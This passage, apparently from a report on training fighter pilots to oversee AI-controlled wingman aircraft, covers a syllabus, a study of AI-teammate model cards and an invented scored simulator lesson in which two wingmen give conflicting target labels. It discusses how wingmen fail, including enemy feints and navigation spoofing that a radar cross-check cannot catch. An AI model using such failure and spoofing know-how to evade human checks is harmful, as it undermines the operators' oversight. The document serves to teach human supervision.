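| 2. Every class of failure | Meets missed targets, false targets, wrong labels, false positions, lost links and enemy feints in the simulator | Practice with missed faults did not help the Berlin students reject wrong diagnoses |
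| 3. A quick check and a fallback order | Practises both until they take seconds | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had few ways to check its display |
| 4. An opposing team | Faces people who change their deceptions from mission to mission | Patriot crews later handled familiar accidents better than new ones |
| 5. Live flight | Compares the real wingman with the simulated one | A simulator contains only the behaviour its designers put in |
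| 6. Debrief | States what they believed at each point, then sees the recording | Some airline-style crews "remembered" warnings that never appeared |
| 7. Retraining | Repeats the relevant parts after each software update | An update can remove old failures and add new ones |

The first step has some direct experimental support. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 students and faculty members each searched for targets while flying a simulated aircraft alongside one flown by an AI. Twenty had read a six-page description of the AI, 20 had flown a practice round with it, and 20 had done neither. The groups' average scores were almost identical, at 1,287, 1,295 and 1,275 points.

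The groups behaved differently, though. The readers quickly learned to leave the dangerous work to the AI, whose aircraft could take more damage, but many then kept to this cautious approach and missed the highest scores. Those who had practised were more willing to let the AI set its own priorities, but reported a weaker understanding of how it worked. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experiment. Nearly all the participants regularly played video games, and the AI followed simple written rules, so pilots might respond differently.

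Knowing about AI in general did not clearly help. Among participants who had read about the wingman's AI or practised with it, those with general AI experience scored lower on a three-question quiz about what it would do than those without (1.45 against 2.11). The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to substitute a general AI course for time with the wingman. Seven participants sent the AI so many detailed orders that they neglected their own aircraft, a habit that instructors should look for early.

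In the second step, most tasks should go well, and some sorties should contain no failure, so that pilots do not come to expect one every time.

A fallback order has to make sense before the pilot knows what is wrong, and it must not depend on the function in doubt. If a wingman's navigation may be wrong, sending it to coordinates could make matters worse. "Hold fire and follow me" is safer, provided the wingman can follow the fighter with its own sensors.

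### One lesson: two wingmen disagree

An F-22 pilot is commanding two FQ-44s, A and B. The display shows one contact 40 nautical miles ahead. A labels it "hostile" and B labels it "airliner". The display also warns that satellite navigation signals are degrading. All the numbers in this lesson are invented for illustration.

The pilot and the contact are closing at 900 knots, or one mile every four seconds. According to the briefing, the pilot must attack or turn away before they are 25 miles apart, which leaves 60 seconds.

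The pilot will notice one more cue only by looking for it. A reports that it is 12 miles from the fighter, but the fighter's radar, which measures the distance directly, shows nine. B's reported distance matches the radar.

A's navigation fault does not show that A has misidentified anything, or that B's airliner label is correct for this contact. If A is plotting its contacts about three miles out of place, the display may have merged two aircraft into one symbol. One could be an enemy fighter and the other an airliner, in which case both labels would be correct.

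In the first ten seconds, the pilot should withhold approval and cancel any earlier approval that is still active. This is feasible but tight, because the median order in the Munich simulator took about nine seconds. The pilot spends the next 15 seconds comparing both wingmen's reported distances with the radar. The pilot then has 15 seconds to point the fighter's own sensors at the contact and see whether there are one or two aircraft, and what they are.

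That leaves 20 seconds to act. If the fighter's sensors confirm an enemy, the pilot can approve an attack that uses B's position data or the fighter's own, but not A's. If the target's identity is still uncertain, the pilot gives the fallback order and turns away. B can keep searching in either case, because nothing suggests that its navigation has failed.

The lesson has 12 runs, and which wingman is right varies so that pilots can't just memorise one answer. In six runs, there is an enemy that the pilot can confirm in time. In three, the only aircraft is an airliner. In the other three, jamming stops the pilot from finding out which wingman is right.

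| Pilot's decision | Enemy that a check can confirm (6 runs) | Airliner only (3 runs) | No check can settle it (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves an attack on the right target, or on an unconfirmed one | +2 | −10 | −10 |
| Withholds approval and gives the fallback order | −2 | +2 | +2 |

The pilot also loses 10 points for attacking the airliner in a run that includes an enemy. An attack in the last column loses 10 points even if the contact turns out to be hostile, because the pilot was guessing. Sending B home without a reason loses one point.

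A perfect score is 24. A pilot who refuses every attack scores 0, and one who approves every attack scores −48 at best. The pass mark is 18, so a pilot can refuse one justified attack and still pass, but fails for approving even one wrongful attack.

An instructor cannot tell from the score whether the pilot understood the problem. Bowers and colleagues paused their simulation every minute to ask where the aircraft were and how much damage they had taken. An instructor could likewise pause a run after 30 seconds and ask which reports the pilot doubts, and why. A pilot who held fire because "A is broken" made a safe decision for a poor reason, and might trust B too much next time.

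One extra, unscored run should show where the radar check fails. If false signals shift the reported positions of the fighter and both wingmen by the same amount, the distances between them will still match, and the formation could cross a border without anyone noticing.

One pass, like one reliance drill, is limited evidence of skill. Someone who wrongly approves one attack in ten has about a 53% chance of making no errors in the six runs that have no justified target. Instructors need to repeat the lesson with new details over several months.

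### Secrecy, flying hours and changing software

Realistic training needs a list of ways to make a wingman fail, which an enemy could use. Many people would need some of that list, since Jensen expects that dozens may interact with a single CCA over a day. Instructors can reduce the risk by teaching what a failure looks like in the cockpit instead of how to cause it. A pilot in the lesson above has to know that A's position can be false, but not which signal would make it false. Too much secrecy is also dangerous, as when the Army's tests showed that Patriot could misclassify aircraft but Patriot crews never learned this in training.

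Flying hours are a smaller obstacle, because most of the syllabus takes place on the ground. The 12 runs take five minutes each, or an hour in total. The few live flights should concentrate on what the simulator gets wrong. Helfrich told the panel that the first mission autonomy flights went as they had in the virtual environment, but that engineers were still learning to account for wind and wind shear.

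Fast software change is harder to manage. Jensen hopes that pilots will one day report a problem after a flight and find a corrected version loaded the next morning. In February 2026, a test aircraft switched from one company's mission autonomy software to another's in flight. A pilot's wingman could therefore start to behave in unfamiliar ways partway through a flight.

Pilots could not repeat the whole syllabus after every software update, so engineers could run the old and new versions through the same simulated missions and list those in which the aircraft acts differently. Pilots would fly a few of these missions before using the new version, and would repeat the full lesson if the update affected target recognition or weapons. After an urgent fix, commanders could give the wingman simpler tasks until pilots had retrained. The comparison would miss any change that appeared only in situations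 nobody had simulated, so occasional surprise tests would still be necessary.

Penney (2022) points out in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* that a replacement for a lost CCA arrives with exactly the same skills. This helps with training, because what a pilot learns about one software version should largely apply to every aircraft of the same type that runs it. However, those aircraft will also share any faults the pilot has not yet met.

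### Should designers fix the weaknesses instead?

Some engineers would argue that designers should remove any weakness pilots can learn to recognise, and for many faults they are right. Training can become an excuse for poor design, and a tired pilot will sometimes forget it, whereas a repaired display works every time. For example, the default altitude that put aircraft above the clouds in Munich should have been corrected in the design rather than covered in training.

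Other weaknesses will remain, because red teams cannot foresee every attack on the system and a distant contact may be ambiguous to any sensor. Even when designers know how to correct a fault, pilots may have to fly with it until the fix arrives. The commander remains responsible for the aircraft's attacks in the meantime.

Designers can also use training results to find what to fix. If 15 of 20 pilots fail the same run, the display is probably at fault, and the squadron should send the recording to the engineers before it schedules more practice. The EOU is well placed to start, since its members already talk to the software companies almost every day.
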